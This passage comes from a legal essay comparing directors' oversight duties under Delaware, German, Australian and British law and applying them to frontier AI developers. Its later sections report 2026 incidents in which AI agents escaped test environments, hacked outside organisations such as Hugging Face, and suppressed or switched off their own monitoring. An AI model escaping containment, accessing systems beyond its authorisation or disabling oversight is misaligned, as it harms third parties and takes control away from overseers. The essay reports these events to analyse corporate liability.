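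The two executives also mishandled Star's dealings with its bank. Customers used Chinese payment cards to withdraw money for gambling, which the card company prohibited, and Star misled the bank by implying that the money was spent on hotels and entertainment. Martin did nothing to correct this. Bekier saw a warning letter from the bank and did not look into it.

Justice Lee thought hindsight had clouded the case against the non-executives. The case centred on two resolutions, in November 2017 and February 2018, that raised the credit limits of established junket operators. The regulator said the directors should have asked then whether Star ought to be dealing with the junkets at all. Lee held that the directors could reasonably concentrate on whether the operators would repay the money, and assume that management would tell them about any more serious problems.

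### What directors must read, ask and challenge

Lee did not accept that the directors' papers were too long to read. In one 235-page pack, an appendix mentioned that a junket operator had reportedly been detained in China over alleged money laundering, but the paper it was attached to did not draw attention to this. According to Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, Lee held directors responsible for how much management sends them and when, so they should insist on papers they can digest.

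In Australia, directors may trust management without checking until they know something that would make a careful person suspicious, and then they must investigate. This resembles Delaware's red-flag claim, but the Australian test also covers warnings that directors missed through carelessness. *Star Entertainment Group judgment* (Linwood, 2026) explains that another provision, section 189, presumes a director's reliance on information or advice was reasonable if certain conditions are met.

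Lee also expected directors to challenge management, even on subjects outside their expertise. He felt a "sense of disquiet" that Star's minutes showed so little challenge, apart from one director's questions about how the company assessed credit. The non-executives did not testify, and Lee did not hold that against them. If they had been on a German management board, they would have had to prove that they took proper care, and the minutes would have provided little evidence of it.

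The directors fell far short of good practice and still won, but this was partly because of how the regulator framed its case, so the result is an imperfect guide to how demanding the standard is. The regulator accused the executives of withholding information and the directors of failing to act on risks which that information would have revealed, and the first accusation undermined the second. It also claimed that Star's casino licences were at greater risk than Lee thought was apparent at the time. In a separate case, the Federal Court fined Star A$260 million for money-laundering violations, which left it on the brink of administration, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Aussie casino given monster fine for money-laundering breaches*. The company was therefore in real danger, but section 180 requires a judge to consider what the directors could have foreseen.

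The executives' defences are relevant to any company whose safety staff report to the chief executive. Bekier relied on Australia's business judgment rule, but the rule protects only conscious decisions, and he admitted that he had not considered the matter. Mondaq's *ASIC v Bekier* adds that forwarding him an email marked only "FYI" was enough for him to be treated as knowing its contents. Martin argued that she reported to Bekier and that he should have told the board. Lee rejected this because she knew that the board had not heard about the risks and, as company secretary, she could go directly to its chair. But he did not expect her to recommend that Star stop dealing with the junkets. On this reasoning, an Australian head of safety with access to the board would have to tell it about a failed test that the chief executive was hiding, but might not have to recommend a delay.

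### Business risk and AI guidance in Australia

Section 180 also covers dangers that involve no breach of regulations. The Legal 500's *When Inaction Constitutes A Breach Of A Director's Duties* (2026) describes a case about funeral funds sold mainly to First Nations Australians. In 2017 an insurer doubled the premiums it charged one of the funds, which exposed the fund to a substantial risk of insolvency. The new chief executive, Bryn Jones, learned of the increase within weeks but failed to investigate its effect or look properly at alternatives. The Federal Court held that he had breached his duties. Besides the business risk, the case involved a conflict of interest that Jones had failed to deal with, because two of the group's directors ultimately owned the insurer.

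Lee's remarks about AI in the Star judgment concern directors who use it to summarise their papers. He did not object, but said companies should have a formal policy on it and directors must still read the papers themselves. In October 2025 Australia's National AI Centre, a government body, published its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which covers the AI systems a company builds or uses. It recommends deciding who is accountable, measuring and managing risks, testing and monitoring systems, and keeping humans in control. The guidance is voluntary and does not define directors' duties, but a judge applying a negligence standard might consider it when deciding what a reasonable director would have done at the time. Similar guidance did little to help SolarWinds' shareholders in Delaware, who had to show bad faith.

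### Britain: Barings and the duty to supervise

British directors owe two duties that bear on oversight. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires them to act in the way they believe, in good faith, will best promote the company's success for its shareholders, while considering matters such as long-term consequences and the effect on the community. Section 174 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence. The court asks what a reasonably diligent person in the director's job would have done, and expects more of a director who has special knowledge. Section 232 voids any clause in the company's constitution that would excuse a director's negligence, so a British company cannot protect careless directors this way, as a Delaware company can.

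The leading authority on supervision is *Re Barings plc (No 5)*, which followed the collapse of Barings, a London bank, in February 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had lost £827 million while reporting large profits from trading that was supposed to carry little risk. He ran both the trading desk and the office that recorded and settled its trades, which helped him hide the losses. His superiors in London did not find out how supposedly low-risk trading could be so profitable.

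Mr Justice Jonathan Parker banned three of the bank's former directors from running companies for four to six years, although they had not taken part in the fraud. He held that directors must keep a sufficient understanding of the company's business and must supervise the tasks they delegate. How much supervision is enough depends on the director's role and the circumstances. The duty to understand the business goes further than what Zurn asked of Boeing's board, when she said that directors need reporting rather than technical expertise. Under *Barings*, a director of an AI developer would have to understand the business well enough to notice when a report made no sense, though she would not have to read code.

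The government seeks these bans under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986. If a company has become insolvent, a court must ban a director for two to fifteen years if it finds that his conduct made him unfit. A court may also ban an unfit director of a solvent company if the government asks it to in the public interest.

### Shell: who may sue over a strategy?

Shareholders need a court's permission to pursue a derivative suit in England. They must first show a prima facie case, and the court has to refuse if a director trying to promote the company's success would not continue the claim. In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental charity with 27 shares in the oil company Shell, applied for permission to sue Shell's eleven directors. It argued that they had breached sections 172 and 174 because their climate strategy was inadequate and endangered the company as the world moved away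 from fossil fuels. It also said they had not responded properly to a Dutch court's order that Shell cut its emissions.

Mr Justice Trower refused permission in May and again, after a hearing, in July. ClientEarth wanted him to recognise specific duties on climate, such as giving the risk appropriate weight. He thought these too vague to enforce and inconsistent with the principle that directors decide how to balance competing considerations. ClientEarth would have had to show that no reasonable board could have chosen Shell's strategy, and its evidence fell far short of showing this. Trower also noted that most shareholders had voted for the strategy. He suspected that the charity was suing to advance its own policies rather than to benefit Shell. The Court of Appeal refused to hear an appeal.

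Shell's directors had considered climate change and adopted a strategy, so the ruling does not establish that British directors are safe from suits over long-term risks, as is sometimes assumed. ClientEarth disagreed with the Shell board's judgment, much as Citigroup's shareholders disagreed with their board's judgment about mortgages. Trower did not have to consider a board that had never examined a major risk. A court would have no judgment to respect in that case, and the directors would be more like those of Barings.

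### One AI developer under four laws

| | Fault required | Is business risk covered? | Who sues? | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Bad faith | Unsettled | Shareholders for the company, or the company itself | Damages paid to the company |
| Germany | Negligence, with the burden of proof on the executive | Yes, if it threatens the company's existence; otherwise under the general duty of care | Supervisory board; rarely shareholders | Damages paid to the company |
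| Australia | Negligence | Yes | ASIC; also the company, or shareholders with a court's permission | Fines and bans; damages are possible |
| Britain | Negligence | Yes, but courts respect good-faith business judgments | The company, its liquidator, or shareholders with a court's permission; the government for bans | Damages paid to the company, and bans |

Suppose the board of Pellworth, the hypothetical AI developer, never arranged to receive reports on safety tests. The directors assumed the engineers were dealing with safety and did not choose to stay ignorant. No law required any tests. Testers find that a model's safeguards do not work, but nobody tells the board. Pellworth releases the model and again loses $300 million because of the attack on the city's water pumps.

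In Delaware, a shareholder suing an AI company's directors would ask the judge to infer bad faith from the importance of safety to the company, as Strine did with food safety in *Marchand*. Her claim might then survive a motion to dismiss, although the directors would reply that the danger was a business risk. They would win at trial if they could show that they had honestly believed the engineers had the danger under control.

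That belief would not be enough to protect members of a German management board. They would have to prove that a careful manager could have left safety entirely to the engineers, which would be very difficult if the company's main product could cause a disaster. They might have more success showing that the loss would have happened anyway. The supervisory board would have to consider suing them, but if it had never asked about safety either, shareholders might have to wait for new members to take over before it sued.

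In Australia, ASIC could seek fines and bans without proving that Pellworth had lost money. Pellworth's directors would cite Star, where the non-executives won because management had kept bad news from them. But Star's non-executives had received reports and favourable outside reviews, whereas Pellworth's directors had nothing to rely on. ASIC would still need to specify exactly what a reasonable director would have done and when, because many of its claims against Star's board failed on such points. Any executive who knew about the failed tests and did not tell the directors would be in a worse position than the directors.

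In Britain, the directors would probably have breached section 174, but the company would be unlikely to sue them. A shareholder would have a better chance than ClientEarth had of getting permission to sue on the company's behalf, because this board never adopted a strategy on safety. If the $300 million made Pellworth insolvent, a liquidator could sue the directors for damages and the government could seek to ban them from serving as directors. If Pellworth were a subsidiary, as DeepMind is, its parent would decide whether to sue, unless Pellworth became insolvent.

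## What the cases have in common, and the dispute over them

Delaware's rulings on directors' oversight follow a rough pattern, with several exceptions. The third column gives the shareholders' allegations for suits that survived a motion to dismiss, because no court has made findings on them after a trial.

| Company and year of ruling | Harm | The board's record | Binding law at stake? | How the suit fared |
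|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allis-Chalmers (1963) | Price-fixing | No sign that directors knew | Yes | Directors won |
| Caremark (1996) | Kickbacks to doctors | Ethics manual, hotline, legal advice | Yes | Settled; directors paid nothing |
| AmSouth (2006) | Fines for not reporting suspicious activity | Compliance staff, yearly briefings | Yes | Dismissed |
| Citigroup (2009) | Subprime mortgage losses | Risk committee; warnings mostly public | No | Dismissed |
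| Blue Bell (2019) | Three deaths from listeria | No committee or regular discussion of food safety | Yes | Survived, then settled |
| Clovis (2019) | Collapse in share price | Slides showed that managers were inflating trial results | Yes, through drug approval rules | Survived |
| Kandi (2020) | Unreliable financial reports | Audit committee seldom met | Yes | Survived |
| AmerisourceBergen (2020) | Unsafe cancer syringes | Warnings without recorded follow-up | Yes | Survived; dismissed in 2023 |
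| Boeing (2021) | 346 deaths | No committee or regular discussion of airplane safety | Yes | Survived; settled for $237.5 million |
| Marriott (2021) | Theft of guests' data | Regular briefings, repairs under way | Mostly no | Dismissed |
| SolarWinds (2022) | Hack of customers' systems | Two committees, one briefing in 26 months | No | Dismissed |
| McDonald's directors (2023) | Sexual harassment | Special meeting, new training, hotline | Yes | Dismissed |
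| Facebook (2023) | Misuse of users' data | Directors allegedly knew of violations | Yes, a consent order | Survived; settled for $190 million |
| Regions (2025) | Illegal overdraft fees | A lawyer's warning, then a long delay | Yes | Survived |
| Boeing (2026) | Door plug blowout | Frequent meetings, detailed reports, attempted repairs | Yes, for some warnings | Dismissed; shareholders appealed |

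Every suit that survived involved binding law or something close to it. But a violation was not enough, since AmSouth paid $50 million in penalties and its directors still won. In the suits that survived, the board also had no regular way of hearing about the risk, or had allegedly received specific warnings and failed to act on them. Directors usually won if the documents showed that they heard about the risk while managers tried to reduce it, even if the managers failed. The size of the loss mattered much less. Citigroup's directors, for example, won despite enormous losses.

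In *Conceptualizing Caremark*, Shapira (2025) traces the pattern to the signs judges use to infer bad faith. In a no-system claim, judges ask how central the risk was. In a red-flag claim, they ask how clear the warning was and how closely it matched the later disaster. In a law-breaking claim, they ask how clear the law was and how widely the company broke it.

AmerisourceBergen fits this badly. Its syringe pharmacy brought in about $14 million, a tiny fraction of the group's revenue, so the risk was hardly central. The directors had also hired a law firm to look for weaknesses and heard from the chief compliance officer about work to fix them. The judge still held the lack of recorded follow-up against them. In 2026, Boeing's directors got credit for similar efforts by management, even though the directors had read that those efforts had achieved little.

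The SolarWinds decision is hard to reconcile with the one about Kandi, an auto parts company that struggled for years to meet the legal requirements for financial reporting. Kandi had an audit committee, but the judge dismissed it as the "trappings of oversight" because it met only sporadically. SolarWinds' committees did little more about cybersecurity, yet its directors won. The most likely explanation is that the law regulates financial reporting in detail but did not specify how SolarWinds should secure its software.

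### How many suits survive, and how many win

Richards, Layton & Finger's *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-‘Marchand’ Caselaw* counts nine more Delaware opinions on oversight claims in the three years or so after the Blue Bell ruling. The courts refused to dismiss four of the nine claims. For comparison, Skadden's *Delaware Courts Examine Caremark After Marchand and Clovis* (2020) describes Blue Bell and Clovis as the first oversight claims to survive in more than two decades.

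Nine opinions are too few to establish a rate, and the result depends on which cases are counted. Shapira lists five surviving suits from the same period, including one over pipeline safety that the law firm may have left out because it involved a limited partnership rather than a corporation. A count of opinions also misses suits that settled before a ruling. It can miss rulings delivered from the bench, such as the 2023 Facebook ruling, because the main legal databases don't carry them.

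*Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025) examined every Delaware oversight case since the doctrine began and concluded that the supposed revolution in directors' duties is "more rhetoric than reality", because courts rarely hold directors liable. This does not contradict the 44% figure, since a suit can survive a motion to dismiss and still end without a finding against anyone.

No shareholder is known to have won an oversight claim at trial in Delaware. None of the surviving suits had produced such a win when Shapira's article appeared in 2025, and the Facebook trial later that year ended in a settlement. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the AmerisourceBergen suit in 2024. Trials are rare in shareholder litigation generally. Shapira cites one study that found only five final verdicts after a full trial in five years of derivative and class actions, and another that found only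 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies paid from their own pockets.

Settlements have grown, however. Shapira consulted a running list of the largest derivative settlements on The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability. Before 2019 the list included no oversight suits, but by 2023 they made up five of the top ten. The list doesn't show the size of a typical settlement, and it leaves out suits that ended with no payment.

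### Did access to records start a new era?

Shapira (2021), in *A New Caremark Era*, argued that the surviving cases owed less to a change in the standard of liability than to shareholders' greater ability to meet it. Shareholders had always needed to show what directors knew before they could question anyone under oath, and most could not. Then judges began to grant more books-and-records demands, including some for emails. At the same time, the idea of mission-critical risk made judges more willing to count a board's silence about such a risk against the directors.

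The Kandi case is his best evidence. One shareholder sued in a New York federal court three days after the company announced irregularities in March 2017, and lost quickly. Another demanded records that May, fought the company for more than a year, and filed a 116-page complaint in Delaware in February 2019, and that suit survived. Two suits in different courts are a weak basis for comparison, but the underlying misconduct was the same.

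Some practitioners answered that the first few cases to survive dismissal simply had terrible facts. Shapira also weakened his own emphasis on emails by conceding that the judges in Blue Bell and Kandi relied on the absence of documents. In Clovis and AmerisourceBergen, they relied mostly on board papers that shareholders could have obtained under the older, stricter approach.

That concession matters more since Delaware restricted access to records in March 2025. Shapira predicted in 2021 that the trend was "here to stay", partly because shareholders had good access to records. The new statute should end the trend if emails were decisive, but many strong claims should still survive if minutes and board papers were usually enough, as in his own examples. In his 2025 article, Shapira was more cautious and warned that some of the trends he described might reverse within three or four years.

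Commentators disagree about whether the August 2026 Boeing ruling was such a reversal. In May, Bloomberg Law described the suit as a chance for the court to expand directors' liability. After the court ruled the other way, Skadden presented the ruling as a clear restatement of long-standing law. Yim and colleagues, of the law firm Fried Frank, saw it as a return to an earlier emphasis on how unlikely these claims are to survive. They point to Zurn's view that once a board has set up a reporting system and is monitoring it, its responses to what it learns are business decisions that deserve deference, even when the reports concern legal violations.

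Skadden's reading fits the table better, because directors who could show regular reporting and attempts to fix problems had been winning since AmSouth. But Yim and colleagues are right that deferring to a board's response to continuing violations goes further than McCormick did in the Regions case.

These law firms have a stake in the dispute. Sullivan & Cromwell represented the defendants, while Skadden and Fried Frank advise companies and boards. Skadden's article carries a notice that some states consider it advertising. When Boeing's directors lost in 2021, Frost Brown Todd, another business law firm, objected in *The Yin and the Yang of Delaware Corporate Law* that the ruling was "an exercise in hindsight". Such firms have reasons to reassure directors, but they also have a reason to alarm them, because worried boards buy more advice.

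### Whom is the duty for?

Bubb and Cohen (2026), in *Splitting Caremark's Atom*, ask why a claim usually requires both a violation of law and a risk central to the business. If the duty exists to protect shareholders, requiring a violation of law makes little sense, because an unmonitored business risk can hurt them just as badly. For example, they say the duty does not cover the board's inattention before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. If the duty is instead meant to make companies obey the law, it should not matter whether the violation was central to the business.

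Bubb and Cohen answer that Delaware has combined two purposes, making companies obey the law and protecting shareholders. The first keeps the duty from covering every business failure, and the second keeps it from covering every violation of the law. Elizabeth Pollman had already interpreted the duty as a way of policing companies' obedience to law in *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* (2019), and Bubb and Cohen cite her among the scholars who recognised its public side.

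One objection to Pollman's reading is that shareholders are an odd choice to enforce public law. Regulators set fines, and on this view a company should be free to break a rule and pay the fine, much as it can break a contract and pay compensation. Shapira replies that fines rarely match the harm, because companies can hide their conduct from regulators. Delaware's corporation statute also allows companies to pursue only lawful business, so directors cannot treat breaking the law as a business option.

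The damages are harder to explain. Suppose a company earns $300 million from an illegal practice and pays $100 million in fines. It is $200 million better off, so it is unclear what its directors owe it. Bubb and Cohen would make them liable for the full $100 million, without subtracting the profit. That would deter directors, but it would also reimburse the company for fines that its illegal earnings had already more than covered.

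Their larger proposal is to replace the oversight duty with two duties:

- A duty to monitor the business would cover operational risks even if no law was at stake. Directors would breach it through gross negligence, but a charter could excuse them from damages.
- A duty to monitor legal compliance would apply however small the activity was within the company. Gross negligence would be enough here too, and no charter could excuse it.

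The first duty would cover the conduct of SolarWinds' directors, but directors would seldom pay damages, because most charters already protect them from monetary liability for gross negligence. It could affect officers more, because their charter protection does not cover derivative suits. The second duty would change the law much more. It could have covered FedEx's illegal cigarette shipments, which a court thought too small to be mission critical, and it would make directors pay damages for conduct well short of bad faith. It would also strengthen Allen's concern about scaring qualified people off boards.

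### Should the duty reach beyond the law?

Many companies set voluntary environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals. After leaving the court, Strine proposed with Smith and Steel, in *Caremark and ESG, Perfect Together* (2021), that boards give legal compliance and related ESG goals to the same committee and managers. The essay treats these goals as part of directors' existing duties. Phillips (2022), in *Director Engagement*, supported this approach, reasoning that the duty to stay informed about a company's activities gives directors a foundation for learning about its social effects.

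The law professor Stephen Bainbridge objected to any extension of liability in his 2021 article *Don’t Compound the Caremark Mistake by Extending it to ESG Oversight*. The article separates ESG matters that the law already regulates from those where compliance is "voluntary or aspirational", and asks whether directors should face liability for failing to monitor the voluntary ones. A company that promises to halve its emissions and misses the target may have broken no law. To hold its directors liable, a judge would have to decide how much attention the promise deserved, which is the kind of judgment Chandler refused to make about Citigroup's mortgages.

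The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Strine and his co-authors advise boards on how to organise their work, and a board could follow that advice without any court enlarging directors' liability. The practical objection to their plan is that a committee responsible for both food safety and voluntary social goals might give too little time to food safety. Strine and his co-authors could answer that the same people often manage both, and that how a factory treats its workers affects whether it makes safe food.

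*Mission Critical ESG* goes further, arguing that the existing cases already depend on whether a risk is critical to the company's success, not on whether it is legal or reputational. The results so far do not support this, because every claim in the table that survived involved some legal rule. *What Should Caremark Encompass?*, which favours a broader duty, describes the position more accurately: the courts have not ruled out claims over business risk, but they have not accepted one either.

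### Safer companies or better minutes?

Directors rarely pay damages, so any benefit from the duty must come mostly from what boards do to avoid being sued. Shapira thinks the threat of a lawsuit deters directors even without verdicts, because they dislike giving sworn testimony and seeing their emails in the press. To measure how often lawyers wrote about the subject, he also counted the articles on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that were tagged as concerning oversight duties. The forum posted five in the ten years before the Blue Bell ruling and 35 in the next four. The early articles advised boards to put compliance on the agenda and keep better minutes, and later ones advised them to rank the company's risks and recruit directors who understood cybersecurity or safety.

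This is good evidence of what lawyers recommended but weaker evidence of what boards did. One of the practising lawyers Shapira asked said that directors used to leave record-keeping to their lawyers but now ask how best to document compliance discussions. Shiman also concludes that the duty's apparent demands have reshaped boardroom practice. Aneiros and Woody (2023) expected more claims and more pressure on directors' and officers' insurance.

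One objection is that boards have only learned to produce documents. Shapira accepts that a company could keep excellent records just for show, but he gives two reasons to expect more than that. A subject that appears on every agenda is harder to neglect, and managers who know that investigators may later read their messages have a reason to behave properly. The second reason has been somewhat weaker since 2025, because shareholders can now seldom get those messages before they sue. The first still holds, although a board can discuss a subject every quarter and learn little about it.

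Shapira also argues that suits damage the reputations of companies that deserve it. Blue Bell had recovered quickly from the outbreak and was the country's fifth-largest ice cream maker in 2016. After the 2019 ruling, he says, press coverage turned to the company's systemic disregard for food safety. But he doesn't show that its sales changed.

Whether oversight suits mean fewer people get hurt is a separate question, and Shapira wrote in 2021 that it was too early to measure the suits' costs and benefits. By 2025 he thought their revival would probably help society overall, but he warned that it could discourage companies from investing in remedies. A company that fixes a problem creates a record that it knew about it, which a shareholder might later use against its directors.

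Boeing is the most detailed example of reform. Its board set up a safety committee and began receiving fuller reports, but a plane still left the factory without its door plug bolts. The changes may have prevented other accidents, but there is no way to count accidents that didn't happen.

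## Whether a catastrophic AI risk would make directors liable

A shareholder who sued a frontier developer's directors after an AI disaster would have to show that the risk was central to the company, that the directors knowingly neglected it, and that the company lost money as a result. She would also want to identify a law the company had broken, because every oversight suit that has survived in Delaware involved binding law or something close to it. The United States had almost no law written for frontier AI until January 2026, when California's first statute on the subject took effect. That July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers.

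### Is severe AI harm mission critical?

A catastrophic AI risk is almost certainly mission-critical for OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies sell little besides AI models, much as Blue Bell sold little besides ice cream, and a disaster that drove away customers or led governments to ban a model could ruin either of them. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, an essay from Harvard University's ethics centre, lists situations in which AI harm could support an oversight claim. The first is when AI is "the very essence" of a company's business.

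The developers' own warnings would make it hard for their directors to call the danger far-fetched. Four nonprofits quote many of these warnings in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which they filed in California against five developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. A Google DeepMind paper described harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". These statements, like the warnings in Anthropic's stock-market filing, would help show that directors knew which risk to watch.

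Directors of Alphabet and Meta have a better argument. Both companies earn most of their money from advertising, so the directors could describe frontier models as one product line among many. The shareholder would answer that a single model could cause more damage than the whole company could pay for, and that AmerisourceBergen's syringe pharmacy was a far smaller part of its group.

The Harvard essay also suggests that an AI risk might be the "extreme hypothetical" that Glasscock mentioned in the SolarWinds case, and so count as mission critical. This misreads him, because he had already accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for SolarWinds. His hypothetical, as Zurn quotes it, involved "liability for bad faith actions of directors" over a business risk. The directors' conduct would therefore have to be extreme, and an honest misjudgment is not bad faith even if the risk endangers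 millions of people.

### Which laws could a developer break?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these large developers must:

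- write, publish and carry out a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year;
- publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it, including the results of safety assessments;
- send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
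- give employees an internal channel for reporting dangers.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A shareholder could still bring a derivative suit, because she would not be suing under SB 53. She would cite the violation as evidence that the directors had knowingly let the company break the law, as Facebook's shareholders cited a consent order that only a federal agency could enforce.

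New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These rules bind American companies that offer such models in Europe, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

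Suppose a developer has planned a three-week test of whether a new model would help someone attack a power grid. Before these laws, its directors could cancel the test to save time, and a Delaware judge would have treated that as a business decision. If the developer's published framework promises the test, cancelling it may now be illegal, and directors have no discretion to break the law. Zurn quotes an earlier Delaware ruling in which business risks are "shades of gray" and legal compliance risks are "black and white."

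SB 53 still leaves large gaps. Pho reports that the law did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents in July (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026), likely in part because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. If California agreed, directors could no longer describe failing to monitor those models as merely a business risk.

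Older laws may fill part of the gap. In September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that the suit relies partly on California's anti-hacking law. The nonprofit argues that developers cannot escape responsibility by saying that "an AI did it". Nobody at OpenAI is said to have told the agents to attack, so a court may have to decide whether a company breaks an anti-hacking law when its software does something the company did not want.

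The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, relies on even broader laws, against unfair competition and public nuisance. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This weighing closely resembles a business judgment, so it would be hard to show that directors knew they were breaking the law before a court had ruled. If the state wins an injunction, however, the directors will have a specific order to obey, and a shareholder could later use that order as Facebook's shareholders used the one against their company.

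### Breaking the company's own safety framework

A company's internal policy is not normally legally binding, but SB 53 penalises large developers for failing to comply with their own published frameworks. In the earlier Pellworth example, the head of safety would have had a much stronger argument for delay if the company's policy had been part of an SB 53 framework.

The rule creates more legal risk for a board that approves a more careful framework. A developer that promises an outside test before every release can break the law by skipping one, while a developer that promises only "appropriate" testing can hardly break its promise. A developer can also weaken its framework, although SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

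A dispute over OpenAI shows how such a breach might arise. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but has not done so for its latest releases. Separately, the state's November complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies, as part of the state's case that the company misled the public.

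A shareholder who proved a breach would still have to show what the directors knew. Frameworks are long, and many of their terms need interpretation. Zurn wrote that a court does not find bad faith in hindsight when a director honestly believed she was acting lawfully. If OpenAI's lawyers told the board that the company had kept its commitments, and the directors believed them, the lawyers' mistake would not make the directors liable.

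### The agents that got out

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations.

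OpenAI later told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents by the time he sued, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which adds that the total does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

A red-flag claim over the July attack would depend mainly on warnings that came before it. Bonta says that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. According to his complaint, OpenAI's models had also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the nonprofit's September suit goes further, claiming that OpenAI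 knew its agents were running amok.

Showing that warning signs were "ignored or missed" is enough for the state but not for a shareholder. A shareholder would have to show that the warnings reached the directors and that the directors ignored them, which may be bad faith, since merely missing them is carelessness. Bonta does not need to prove what the board knew. He sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls and named no directors, although he left room to add up to 100 defendants later.

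It is still unclear from the public record whether anyone had told the foundation's safety committee about earlier escapes, and even less is public about what Anthropic's directors heard. On this evidence, a red-flag claim over the July attack itself would probably fail against either board.

### What the directors did next

A claim over a later incident would be stronger, because no director of OpenAI could have missed the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot". In August a group of state attorneys general wrote to demand answers, saying that OpenAI had failed to test its technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI's directors could not say they did not know what these letters were about, as Boeing's directors could about the notices from their regulator.

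The directors would defend themselves by pointing to the company's response to the attack. OpenAI promised tighter controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and more money for monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It also published technical and independent reports on the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their riskier training or testing, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October. By contrast, Boeing's board postponed its own investigation after the Lion Air crash and let the planes keep flying.

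A pause is unusually good evidence of good faith because it costs the company money. It is not conclusive, since managers may have ordered it without the board or mainly to calm regulators. A company that stops work because its safeguards are inadequate has also admitted that it knows they are. A board that approved a restart after learning that the safeguards were still inadequate might be in a worse position than one that had never paused.

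Not all of the fixes have worked. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but according to the state's complaint, training continued for two hours before staff stepped in. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off the monitoring itself.

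Under the door-plug ruling, these failures would not by themselves show bad faith. Zurn quoted an earlier decision, which said that claims that "quibble with the timing or success of corrective action necessarily fail". The October discovery is more troubling than the September escape, though. If agents can switch off the alarms, a month without alerts may mean only that the alarms were off. Directors who have been told this and still treat an absence of alerts as good news would have difficulty claiming that they had a working reporting system.

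OpenAI objects that California has singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This may be a fair complaint about the lawsuit, but it would do little for directors elsewhere, because once several companies have published such incidents, no frontier developer's board can easily claim it had never heard of the danger. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that published incidents make this kind of harm foreseeable even if nobody could predict what a particular agent would do. This argument is strong under Australian or British negligence standards, but it is not enough in Delaware.

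No shareholder is publicly known to have sued over the 2026 incidents. Some may have demanded company records, since a demand is a private letter that usually becomes public only if the company refuses it and the shareholder goes to court. OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times would give a shareholder who demanded records a good chance of meeting the credible-basis test. She might then learn from the minutes whether the directors had heard about any of these incidents before July.

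### Three boards after the same disaster

Pellworth, Tarnside and Oxmoor are invented AI developers. All three are Delaware companies large enough for SB 53's heaviest duties to apply, and each has seven directors who served throughout. Each company promises in its framework not to sell a model until an outside laboratory has tested the model's safeguards and found them adequate. Each nevertheless sells a model with weak safeguards. Criminals use each model to black out a city, and its developer pays $2 billion to settle the resulting claims.

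At Pellworth, the directors never discussed safety. Managers wrote the framework, then skipped the outside test. No director asked whether the company was following the framework, or arranged for anyone to report on it.

Tarnside's board has a safety committee that meets every month. The committee learned that two earlier models had gone on sale with the outside test only partly finished. Managers blamed a shortage of testers, hired more and introduced a checklist, and the committee accepted this. The third model then went on sale with its outside test also only partly finished, and managers did not mention it.

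Oxmoor's general counsel told the directors in writing that the model had failed the test, that selling it would violate the framework and therefore SB 53, and that the fine could not exceed $1 million. Waiting for better safeguards would cost $200 million in sales, and the directors voted to sell the model.

| | Pellworth | Tarnside | Oxmoor |
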